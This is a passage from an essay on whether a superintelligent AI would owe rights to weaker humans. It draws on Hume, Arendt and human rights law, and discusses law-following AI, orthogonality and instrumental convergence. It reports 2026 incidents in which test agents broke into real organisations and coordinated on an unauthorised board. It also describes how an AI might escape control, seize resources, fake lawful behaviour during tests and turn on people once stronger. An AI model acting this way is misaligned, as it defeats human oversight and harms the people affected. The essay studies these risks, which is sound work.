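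Gauthier could answer that he is arguing with people who don't care about the beggar, and that telling them about pain won't persuade them. That is fair, and it applies to a superintelligence that doesn't care about people, but it concerns what could motivate such an agent. It doesn't show that an agent with nothing to gain from people would do them no wrong by using them. *Glaucon's Problem* quotes Gauthier's admission that the hard part is "the step from hypothetical agreement to actual moral constraint". If the agent would not have made even a hypothetical agreement with people, Gauthier has no agreement from which to derive a constraint.

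### Who makes the rules and who has rights under them

One can accept Hobbes, Hart and Gauthier's explanations of why self-interested agents would set up rules and still deny that the rules protect only those agents. Baier gives the example of children, who make no laws but have rights under the laws that adults agree on. Martha Nussbaum similarly argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that the social contract tradition confuses the question of who designs a society's principles with the question of whom the principles are for. As Zagorac notes, Nussbaum thinks that Hume's test would exclude people with disabilities as well as women and animals.

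Defenders of Hume can say that he never meant to exclude any human being. Simon Hope, whom Zagorac also cites, points out that Hume writes about another *species*, and takes him to assume that no two humans are ever so unequal. Hume may have thought so, and enslaved people did sometimes make their owners feel the effects of their resentment, most successfully in Haiti. But a newborn baby whose family is dead can't make anyone feel the effects of hers, and somebody who stole her inheritance would still wrong her. If she has rights, then being able to hit back is not a condition of having them. Hope's defence also wouldn't help people against a superintelligence, because it covers only relations between humans.

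Hart's appeal to approximate equality explains where law comes from and why it works, without implying that the victims of a master race have nothing to complain of. He calls it a painful fact that societies can last while protecting only some of their members, and he says that excluding people who are willing to obey the rules offends the principles that modern states at least claim to hold.

Taken literally, Hume says that the weak creatures have no rights because they are weak, which implies that people under a superintelligence would have none either. Baier suggests a more charitable reading, that the weak cannot depend on rules that serve the strong to cover them too. Hume would then be warning the creatures rather than giving us permission to rob them. On this reading, a superintelligence might still wrong people by taking what they have, but Hume gives no reason to think that taking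 it would be wrong.

A third reading does better, and it draws on Hume's own ideas. He says that justice owes its existence to its usefulness "to the public". When he says that restraints on the strong would be useless, he seems to count only the strong, who would suffer no inconvenience without them. But the creatures would suffer a great deal, so if they are part of the public, a rule that secured their possessions would be extremely useful. Hume's theory of moral judgement gives him reason to include them, because he thinks that we correct our private feelings by looking to the general good and, as Zagorac shows, that our sympathy extends to every thinking being. Someone who judged this way would condemn robbing the weak, whether or not the weak could strike back.

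This is the reading that protects humans, though Hume probably did not intend it, since he says justice would have no place in "so unequal a confederacy". It would let people accuse a superintelligence of injustice, not just unkindness. But like any instrumental ground for rights, it could fail to protect them if the superintelligence also counted as part of the public and gained more from the farmer's valley than she lost.

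## What human rights law could do against a much stronger agent

Human rights law exists to protect the weak from the strong. It is mainly a defence against governments, which are far stronger than any single citizen. It often fails, but some prisoners have gone free because of it. The question is whether it could also work against something stronger than a government.

### Whom human rights law binds

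Human rights treaties are agreements between states, so states bear most of the duties in them. A state must respect rights, for example by not letting its soldiers burn anyone's crops. It must also protect people from others who would burn their crops, and help people who cannot feed themselves. The UN committee that monitors the treaty on economic, social and cultural rights applied these duties to food in 1999, saying that states must ensure that "enterprises or individuals" do not deprive people of access to it.

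Companies have a weaker responsibility. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should avoid harming people's rights wherever they operate. The principles are not a treaty, so they are binding on companies only where a national statute or court makes them so, as France has partly done. Individuals can face trial at the International Criminal Court for the gravest crimes, such as starving civilians as a method of war, but the court's founding statute lets it try only human beings.

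An AI system has no duties under human rights law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern law ultimately directs all its commands at humans. It regulates companies through the people who act for them, and it protects animals by giving duties to humans. Some premodern courts put animals on trial, but a modern court would not charge an animal or a chatbot with a crime.

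The Universal Declaration also presupposes a certain kind of state. According to *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism* (Risse, 2019), it reflects the experience of the industrial age, when there was a state that had a legal apparatus and could at least potentially provide services. The right to education, for example, depends on a state that can build schools.

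### If an AI took a valley

Suppose a company trains an AI that later copies itself to servers in several countries, and no government can control it any more. It earns money online, hires contractors through shell companies and fences off a farming valley in a poorer country for its solar panels. It also diverts the river, so the crops fail and the farmers go hungry.

The farmers' own government did not take the land, so it has not broken its duty to respect their rights. It may have broken its duty to protect them if it took bribes or ignored warnings. But if it did everything it could and failed, it probably has a defence. Under the UN committee's guidance, a state can argue that the cause was beyond its control if it can prove this and show that it asked for international help without success.

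The farmers could also blame the country where the company trained the system, for failing to regulate it. Lawyers disagree about how far a state's human rights duties extend to people abroad, and its government would argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system did. The farmers would have a better chance suing the company for negligence, but it might be bankrupt by then, and damages would not restore the river.

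The AI took the valley, but it has not breached current law, because the law placed no duty on it. A court could therefore correctly find that the farmers are starving and that nobody has violated human rights law, though the farmers would still have a moral right to their food.

They would also have trouble finding a court. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints only against states that have joined the European Convention, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states. UN committees can take complaints from individuals in some cases, but their findings are not binding. A national court would be more useful because it could order the contractors off the land, freeze the shell companies' accounts and tell the owners of the data centres to turn off the servers. These remedies would work as long as the AI depends on people who are afraid of courts.

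No international human rights court has a police force, so each depends on states to carry out its judgments. In *Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of four men whom separatists had imprisoned in Transnistria, a part of Moldova that its government did not control. The court held that Moldova still had to use whatever diplomatic, economic and legal means it had to help them. It also held Russia responsible, because the separatists survived with Russian support. It ordered both states to secure the immediate release of the men still in prison, but the last two got out only in 2007, after serving their full sentences.

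The separatists at least had a patron that the court could name and other states could pressure. An AI that needed no state's support would have no such patron. Hart's point about punishment would apply to an order addressed to the AI itself, because enforcing it would require police or soldiers who could overpower the machine.

### Arendt on people without a state

The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who spent years stateless after fleeing Nazi Germany, described an earlier failure of this kind in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). Eighteenth-century declarations had called human rights inalienable because they were supposed not to depend on any government. After the First World War, millions of people lost their nationality through revolutions, new borders and hostile decrees. Their only remaining rights were those they were supposed to have as human beings, and no institution was willing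 to enforce them.

To tell whether someone has been pushed outside the law, Hannah Arendt suggested asking if he would be better off committing a crime. The police could jail or deport a stateless man merely for being there. If he stole something, he would get a lawyer and a trial like any other thief, and for a while he would have more rights than before. Arendt concluded that people first need a "right to have rights", meaning a place in a political community that will defend them.

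Arendt thought that people nobody needed could be worse off than the oppressed. Slaves had a place in society, however terrible, because their owners needed their labour. The stateless could reach a point where "nobody wants even to oppress them", and she thought their lives were in danger only then. She wrote that the Nazis made sure no country would claim the Jews before starting up the gas chambers. An AI that cleared inhabited land would also have no use for the people on it. Risse worries that something similar could happen in human societies if the rich no longer need other people's work.

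Arendt's argument only partly fits the farmers in the valley. Her refugees were surrounded by functioning states, and a passport from almost any of them would have solved their problem. The farmers already have passports, but their government is too weak to help them. They would be more like the Poles during the Second World War, whose state had lost its territory. Poland's government in exile still had allies that recognised it and fought beside its soldiers. If an AI had overpowered only one country, that country's citizens could hope for similar help, but if it had overpowered every country, there would be nobody left to ask, which is worse than anything Arendt described.

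The farmers would be better off than the stateless in another respect. Arendt's refugees had lost their communities as well as their legal protection. People under a superintelligence might keep their towns, elections and courts, and could still settle disputes with one another by law, though they could not enforce anything against the superintelligence.

Her main claim still holds despite these differences. A right that people have merely as humans protects them very little unless someone with power will act on it. Her remedy was membership in a community strong enough to defend its members. That would not be enough against an agent stronger than every community, so the agent would have to follow the community's laws even though no one could force it to.

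### Building systems to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build law-following AI, meaning agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They define AI agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their employer too much. A drug smuggler does the same when she keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't search her car. If henchmen expect nobody to find out, they break the law.

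The proposal has a legal half and a technical half. The legal half would make an AI agent a "legal actor", meaning that the law would treat its actions as its own and give it duties, but not necessarily rights. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that duties and rights need not go together, since young children have many rights and few duties. They also answer the objection that AI systems are only tools. We blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. If the AI in the valley had been a legal actor with a duty not to take other people's land, the court could at least have identified who had done wrong.

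The technical half is more important when the agent is strong. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's distinction between threatening people with punishment, as a speed limit does, and designing a technology so that the unwanted act is difficult or impossible, as a speed bump does. They take the second approach and want obedience to law to be one of an agent's basic drives. Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but current systems can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language. An agent could look up the law as it changed and consult a lawyer in a hard case.

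Unlike punishment, design requires humans to control the system only while they build and test it, provided that what they build into it lasts. The authors would require anyone who wants to use an agent in government or another high-stakes setting to first show that it follows the law. They do not insist on perfect obedience to every law, and they are open to letting an agent take some legal risks. They care much more about core parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, than about obscure regulations.

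They mainly fear a human ruler with obedient machines. Some human soldiers and clerks refuse illegal orders, and that check would disappear if AI henchmen replaced them. Law-following agents would restore it. It is unclear whether the same design would restrain a superintelligence acting for itself, because the drive to obey the law would have to survive as the system became much more capable. The authors say that agents will not follow the law by default.

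Lawyers have shown a good deal of interest in the idea. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describe a three-day meeting of more than forty scholars but do not claim that the participants agreed. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will simply adapt to superintelligence.

### What an obedient machine could still do

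A law-following AI protects people only as well as the law does. In November 1941 a German decree stripped Jews living abroad, including those the state was deporting, of their citizenship and property. The decree was valid under the German law of the time, and an AI built to follow that law would have carried it out. Whoever controls the law could turn law-following AIs against anyone by changing the law, without reprogramming them.

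O'Keefe and colleagues can answer that they mean laws with democratic authority, including constitutional law. Constitutions can also protect some rules from being changed through ordinary politics. Germany's postwar constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity. An AI could treat such a clause as binding whatever a later government said. This would help against a clumsy tyrant, but somebody still has to decide what the clause means, and a tyrant who controlled the developers could have them train a different system.

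A superintelligence might be able to get the laws it wanted without a tyrant's help. It could draft bills, finance campaigns and persuade voters better than any human lobbyist, without committing a crime. If it wanted a valley, it could obtain a law that allowed compulsory purchase and then follow that law exactly.

A much stronger agent could also do great harm without breaking existing laws. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people often starve when food is available because they have no legal claim to it. He wrote that such deaths can reflect "legality with a vengeance". An AI that bought up a region's grain and water at the market price might break no law, since in most countries private buyers have no duty to feed strangers. The duty to ensure that people can eat falls on states. To protect the region's people, lawmakers would have to give a very powerful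 AI some of the duties of a state as well as those of a private citizen.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the related objection that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when a system does them with superhuman intellect, speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around the rules that stop human traders from manipulating financial markets. Lawmakers wrote those rules for people, who get tired and can make only so many trades a day.

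Many laws also depend on what the offender intended or knew, and people disagree about whether an AI can intend anything. This problem seems less serious, because courts already infer people's intentions from what they do, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer an agent's from its instructions, training and written reasoning. If that failed, the law could forbid the act regardless of intent or knowledge. A company's agent that never makes false statements to get someone's money is obeying the law against fraud, whatever is going on inside it, and the farmers would likewise be content with an AI that left their river alone.

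The most important objection in the case of a superintelligence is that developers might not be able to tell whether they had succeeded in making it obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) warns that developers who cannot verify compliance could end up rewarding systems for simulating it. An agent that behaves lawfully in every test may have a drive to obey the law, or it may have learned to recognise tests. A more capable system would be better at both, so its developers could learn less from a perfect record.

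O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that slaves are the main historical example of people with legal duties and no legal rights. They mention this for completeness, not as a model, and leave open whether some AI systems will have interests that the law should protect. If some do, a legal order that required obedience from them and owed them nothing in return would be hard to defend, especially to a system that could understand the comparison with slavery.

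### Whether AI agents kept within their limits in 2026

The evidence from existing systems is not encouraging. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

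Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. The delay matters legally because a victim cannot sue or ask for an injunction until somebody knows who is responsible.

At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In another case that year, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal.

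Both companies had already told their models in writing to respect the law. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, which required its models to comply with applicable laws, and a 2023 version of Anthropic's, which asked its model to prefer responses less associated with illegal activity. They took these rules as a sign that the companies thought law-following AI was feasible, but said it was unclear how well the models followed them. The incidents suggest that a written rule is far from enough to make a model follow the law dependably.

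These incidents are limited evidence. Anthropic said it had set up its tests incorrectly, so a model may have mistaken a real company for a practice target rather than disregarded the law. A handful of incidents also tells us little about how often agents break rules, because companies run enormous numbers of them. None of this required superhuman power, since human hackers break into companies all the time. The agents failed to restrain themselves while developers could still shut them down, so the incidents help us judge whether training can produce a law-following system, but tell us hardly anything about what would happen if people could no longer stop one.

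If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face on purpose, prosecutors in most countries could have charged her with a crime. They cannot charge the agents, so any legal consequences have to fall on the companies or the people who work for them.

### What official bodies have done

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, published a report on AI. During its inquiry, the committee had quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that AI would supersede humans and asked the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy what this would mean for the human race.

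Most of the report is about more immediate matters, such as discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of challenging a computer's decision. But Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* explains that the committee also recommended prohibiting the development of very powerful AI systems, such as superintelligence, that may be able to evade effective human control, with the details left to a public consultation. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the July attack served as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions.

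Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British law applies mainly once an AI system is in use, and so puts most of the responsibility on users instead of designers. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, adds that regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has no statutory power, so developers deal with it voluntarily. The committee wants Parliament to give the institute legal powers and create a single AI regulator that could order a system off the market.

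These proposals suit the problem better than a right to sue afterwards. A regulator that inspects a system before release needs power over a company, which has offices, bank accounts and directors who fear prison, rather than over a superintelligence. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), who advise businesses at a law firm, doubt in *AI & Human Rights* that a single regulator could understand every industry that uses AI. That may be true of hospitals and solicitors, but it is a weaker objection to a regulator whose job is to prevent uncontrollable systems from existing.

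So far these are only proposals. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments. A separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill has come before Parliament as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law without government support.

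The United States has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). A competitor or a journalist could still point out that a company had broken its word.

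The Council of Europe has drawn up a treaty on AI and human rights, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which according to Mondaq is the first international agreement on AI with binding legal force. States that ratify it must ensure that AI is developed and used in ways consistent with human rights. They do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and governments may well want their most powerful systems for those activities. The UK has signed the convention but not ratified it, and the joint committee has asked for a timetable.

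According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the UN human rights office has said that states should not use some AI systems, or should prohibit particular uses, when they cannot reduce the risks enough. The office also wants states to supervise companies in line with the Guiding Principles. In March 2026, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights asked governments to fund oversight authorities well enough to match the technical scale of AI (Council of Europe, 2026).

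All these measures, binding or not, are addressed to states and companies, and none gives an AI system duties of its own. That is sensible while people can still switch the systems off, but it means the law has to take effect before people lose that ability, and in every country where somebody could build a superintelligence. A British ban would not save the farmers' river if the company had trained its system in another country.

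## Whether a superintelligence would see reason to respect people

If no court or army could stop an AI, people would be safe only if it chose to leave them alone. Some philosophers hope that a superintelligence would choose to, because it would be clever enough to see that using people is wrong. Their argument has four premises:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone happens to think.
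2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Knowing them would move it to act on them.
4. They require it to respect human beings.

The first three predict moral convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals would come to share the same ones as they grew more intelligent. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls the three the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute each one. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out.

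The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If each independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 24 per cent.

### Kant's argument from rationality

Kant's version is the most ambitious. He thought the moral law follows from reason itself and binds every rational being, human or not, so an agent needs no sympathy to see why it should obey. On his view, a superintelligence that worked people to death would be making something like a mistake in reasoning.

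Livingston and Risse describe a reading of Kant's test on which an action is wrong if it would become impossible once everyone did it. If everybody stole, for example, there would be no property to steal. An AI that seized a farming valley would fail this test, but it might not care, because it could guard its own servers by force and would lose nothing if property disappeared. A Kantian would answer that the test is about what an agent can consistently will, regardless of what it stands to lose. But the Kantian would then have to show that an agent who ignores the test is irrational, and not just unfair.

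Christine Korsgaard has tried to show that reason requires us to respect other people. Roughly, she argues that when I choose a goal, I treat it as worth pursuing. Since most of my goals matter only because I chose them, I must value my capacity to choose. Other people have the same capacity, so consistency requires me to value theirs too.

The last step is the hardest. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) cites Allan Gibbard's objection that it seems possible for a tyrant like Caligula to want as much suffering in the world as he can get and still be thoroughly coherent. A machine could also reject an earlier step. If it wants to make paperclips, it may value its own power of choice only because that power leads to more paperclips. Human power of choice does not, so the machine could consistently value its own without valuing that of humans.

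If the Kantian argument worked, the machine would owe people what people owe one another, and any machine that was a rational agent would also have claims on us. Risse observes that human rights are supposed to protect "all and only humans", and thinks this may be too simple once machines have moral status of their own. He is also less confident than Kant about where reason leads. He says people do not know what morality to build into smart machines, or what morality the machines will move towards once they learn for themselves.

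### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known reply to the hopeful argument is the orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. One of those agents is a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that strongly wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

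David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, which supports the thesis. A woman who believes her house is on fire runs outside because she also wants to live. If Hume was right, an AI could be completely certain that killing is wrong and still kill people because it had no desire to avoid doing wrong.

Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. An agent's other desires could be strong enough to override those beliefs, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire them. A machine could also be so alien that it had nothing quite like beliefs or desires and still steered the world efficiently towards some outcome.

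Bostrom also defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This makes his thesis easier to defend, but it doesn't refute Kant's claim, which is about rational agents rather than effective ones. Both could be right. A machine that used people as resources would then be irrational in Kant's sense, but that would do little to protect them.

The thesis is that an intelligent agent with terrible goals is possible, not that one is likely. In 2016 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which step in the case for worry he rejected. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but called this a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature or species is automatically nice, and certainly not humanity. He said the argument also needed the premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously nasty.

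That is a fair criticism of anyone who infers catastrophe from the orthogonality thesis alone. But the thesis still undermines the hopeful argument that intelligence would guarantee good conduct.

### Knowing what is right without wanting to do it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung agrees with those who say a superintelligence would by definition be better than us at moral reasoning, as at everything else, but argues that this would not ensure that it acted morally. It might write the best ethics papers and always give the right answer when asked what it ought to do, but if all it wanted was paperclips, it would have no motive to follow its own advice.

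The strong version of moral internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. If this is true and there are knowable moral truths, it seems that a superintelligence would have to be moved by them.

In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths. In the same group, 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45 per cent towards its denial. If views on the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would favour both objective moral truths and internalism. Dung thinks that believers in moral truth are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

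His main point is that internalism would not protect anyone even if it were true. Consider an amoralist, say a professor who lectures brilliantly on why cruelty is wrong but feels no reluctance to be cruel. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that he is really making a moral judgement when he says "cruelty is wrong", because he lacks the motivation that such a judgement requires. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone by turning them into paperclips, internalists would conclude only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

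This seems right about internalism as a theory of what moral judgements are. Someone who believes in moral truth could make the stronger claim that some facts, such as what agony is like, would change the desires of anybody who fully understood them. A machine that remained indifferent would then be missing some knowledge. But Bostrom also allows that a machine might lack whatever faculty full understanding requires and still be superb at planning. A system that had never felt pain might predict exactly when a prisoner would scream without understanding what is bad about pain.

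### Why a paperclip maximiser would not change its mind

Intelligent people sometimes change their goals after thinking about them. Häggström describes a superintelligence that wants to maximise paperclips and asks itself whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It judges both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, because maximising paperclips is still its goal. Preserving ecosystems would almost certainly produce fewer, so it keeps its original goal.

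An AI that would normally protect its goal can sometimes have reason to change it. Häggström imagines that a stronger AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will destroy the machine and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but will build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The machine rewrites its goal at once because doing so will result in the most paperclips.

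The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that paperclips are not worth much. Häggström answered that if it did, it had never been a pure paperclip maximiser, and its real goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admitted that this answer is partly circular. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a final goal that no discovery would change, which is what people who hope it would see reason deny.

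It follows from his answer that a machine would give up a bad goal on discovering a better one only if somebody had given it, on purpose or by luck, a concern for what is better. If the hopeful argument is wrong, developers cannot expect a machine to develop that concern on its own.

### Why a harmless goal could still be dangerous

Counting sand sounds harmless, and a machine that did only that would have no obvious quarrel with anyone. The worry comes from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Bostrom lists five:

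- *Survival.* A machine that no longer exists can't count anything.
- *Keeping its present goals.* A machine whose goals somebody changes will stop working towards the old ones.
- *Greater intelligence.* A better planner usually gets more of what it wants.
- *Better technology.* It lets an agent do more with the same materials.
- *Resources.* Matter, space and energy are useful for almost any project.

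Even a modest goal might not limit the resources an agent seeks. Suppose an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. If using extra resources had no downside for it, it might use them to check its count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would continue as long as it had no better use for the resources.

Bostrom concludes that an AI whose final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. He adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources". *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky making the same point, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

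For the same reason, good behaviour could end suddenly. Suppose the pi machine can calculate 1,000 units of decimals by cooperating with people, or 1,000,000 units if it takes everything they have. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it should cooperate while its chance of success is below one in 1,000 and attack once the chance is higher. Its goal would not have changed. Years of good conduct would therefore tell people little about what it would do once it was stronger.

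Bostrom qualifies this argument by saying that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent without very good technology, and that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. Other reasons could also outweigh an AI's reason to acquire resources. For example, an AI that cared about people even a little might take what it needed from somewhere else.

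Agar argued in 2016 that developers would probably solve the problem along the way. He granted that a hostile superintelligence would be very hard to stop but thought people were unlikely to create one. Computers were still poor at forming plans and carrying them out in the world. IBM's Watson had beaten the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and could name New Zealand's second-largest city, but it couldn't plan a trip there. He expected machines to acquire this ability gradually, giving people time to make them friendly.

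AI agents can now plan and book such a trip. The ability arrived step by step, as Agar predicted, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show that developers have not always made good use of the time this gave them.

### Whether the argument uses two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual case for worrying about superintelligence contains a mistake. It combines the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control with the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They believe both claims are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

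An AI that could escape human control would need general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders and stay alive, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

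A chess program threatens nobody because it represents nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could also win by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could work this out would not go on to ask whether chess matters. They call it arbitrary to suppose, as people who fear AI seem to, that a superintelligent Go player could conclude that it can't win if someone turns it off, but could not conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go.

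Häggström replies that the machine could certainly *consider* whether some things are more important than Go, but whether it would conclude that they are depends on whether that is true. Greater intelligence makes false beliefs less likely, so a superintelligence would be less likely than we are to think that the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means "more important by the machine's own goals", the machine would be right to believe that nothing is more important than Go.

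The example of the general also supports Müller and Cannon's argument less than it seems to. She gives up a battle because she wants to win the war, so she changes her means but keeps her goal. To support their argument, she would have to question whether her country should be fighting at all, and some very able generals have never done that.

Müller and Cannon's stronger point is that humans think about their goals, change them and act on the new ones. This shows that intelligent agents can do so, but not that all of them would. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives such as eating and breathing, which they never revise. This is not very convincing, because people have starved themselves for a cause. His better argument is that humans and machines are very different, so intelligence and goals could be linked in one and independent in the other.

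The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, draws partly on studies of psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to other people's interests may have a common root. If so, a developer who tried to build the first ability without the second would damage both, which makes a decent superintelligence likely, though not certain. Dung answers that Railton has shown a link between two abilities, not between an ability and a motive. Dung may be underrating Railton's argument, since someone who responds properly to a stranger's pain usually does something about it. But psychopaths are weak evidence about machines, whose minds need not fail in the same ways.

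Even if Müller and Cannon are right, people would still be at risk. They accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Whether a complex goal has to be learned

Petersen tries to derive ethics from intelligence using assumptions that Bostrom already accepts. He starts from the fact that nobody can fully specify even a simple goal in advance. A machine built to maximise paperclips has to determine whether staples count, whether a 20-nanometre paperclip counts if no paper is thin enough for it to hold, and whether an object is still a paperclip when no people or paper are left. If paperclips must have some chance of being useful, the machine has a reason to keep people around.

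Programmers cannot answer every question about a machine's final goal beforehand, so the machine would have to learn what that goal is. This looks impossible. If the machine changes its goal because the goal falls short of some standard, then meeting that standard was already its real goal. If it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma".

Petersen answers that an agent can make a vague goal more precise by fitting it coherently with everything else it believes and wants, without treating any part as beyond question. People seem to do this often. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we think he has changed and improved. "Happiness" is too vague a goal to have guided him all along, so he seems to have done more than learn how to get it. Petersen thinks ethics can "get a foothold" in this kind of reasoning about final goals.

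Petersen then argues that an agent has to be coherent over time. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagines a woman called Hortense who never cares about pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and want to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks that someone whose present and future selves work against each other like this is hardly a single agent, and that to be one she has to cooperate with her future selves.

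An agent can cooperate with itself without respecting others. The most promising way to connect the two is to argue that the distinction between self and others is not very deep, especially for software. An AI could copy itself, merge with another system or rewrite most of its own mind, and Bostrom himself says that a population of such agents might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. If an AI has to take account of a future version of itself that shares few of its memories, it may be arbitrary for it to ignore everybody else.

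The AI could answer that its future versions share its goals and people do not, which gives it a good reason to treat the two differently. Bostrom takes this view when he suggests that for such agents, keeping the same goals would be a large part of what survival means. Gibbard's Caligula is a problem here too, because he could get on well with his future selves and plan decades of cruelty with them.

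Petersen's most persuasive argument is about how a goal gets its content. A machine that has to work out what people meant by "paperclip" has to pay attention to people, and it might take their other wishes into account as well. But it could understand what people meant without caring about it, just as a tax lawyer may know exactly what Parliament intended and use that knowledge to find a loophole.

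### Moral truths that might not favour humans

Even if the sceptics are wrong, and a superintelligence discovers moral truths and acts on them, the philosopher Tim Mulgan warns against assuming that these truths would be good for us. In *What might superintelligences value?*, published by Oxford University Press, he says that every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with almost any goal. In trying to understand the universe, superintelligences might discover a cosmic purpose or a God, and the discovery might transform their desires. Such a God might not care about human beings. Superintelligences designed to be friendly might one day realise that humans "do not matter at all", and set us aside with some regret.

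Mulgan thinks that a machine could be reliably friendly only if it understood first-hand what it is like to have plans fail or to feel pain. That would make it a rational agent, and if Kant was right, rational agents come to share the same values. A narrower machine that was merely good at manipulating its surroundings would never discover them. If those values do not favour humans, developers who tried hard to build a friendly superintelligence might therefore leave people worse off than developers who did not try at all.

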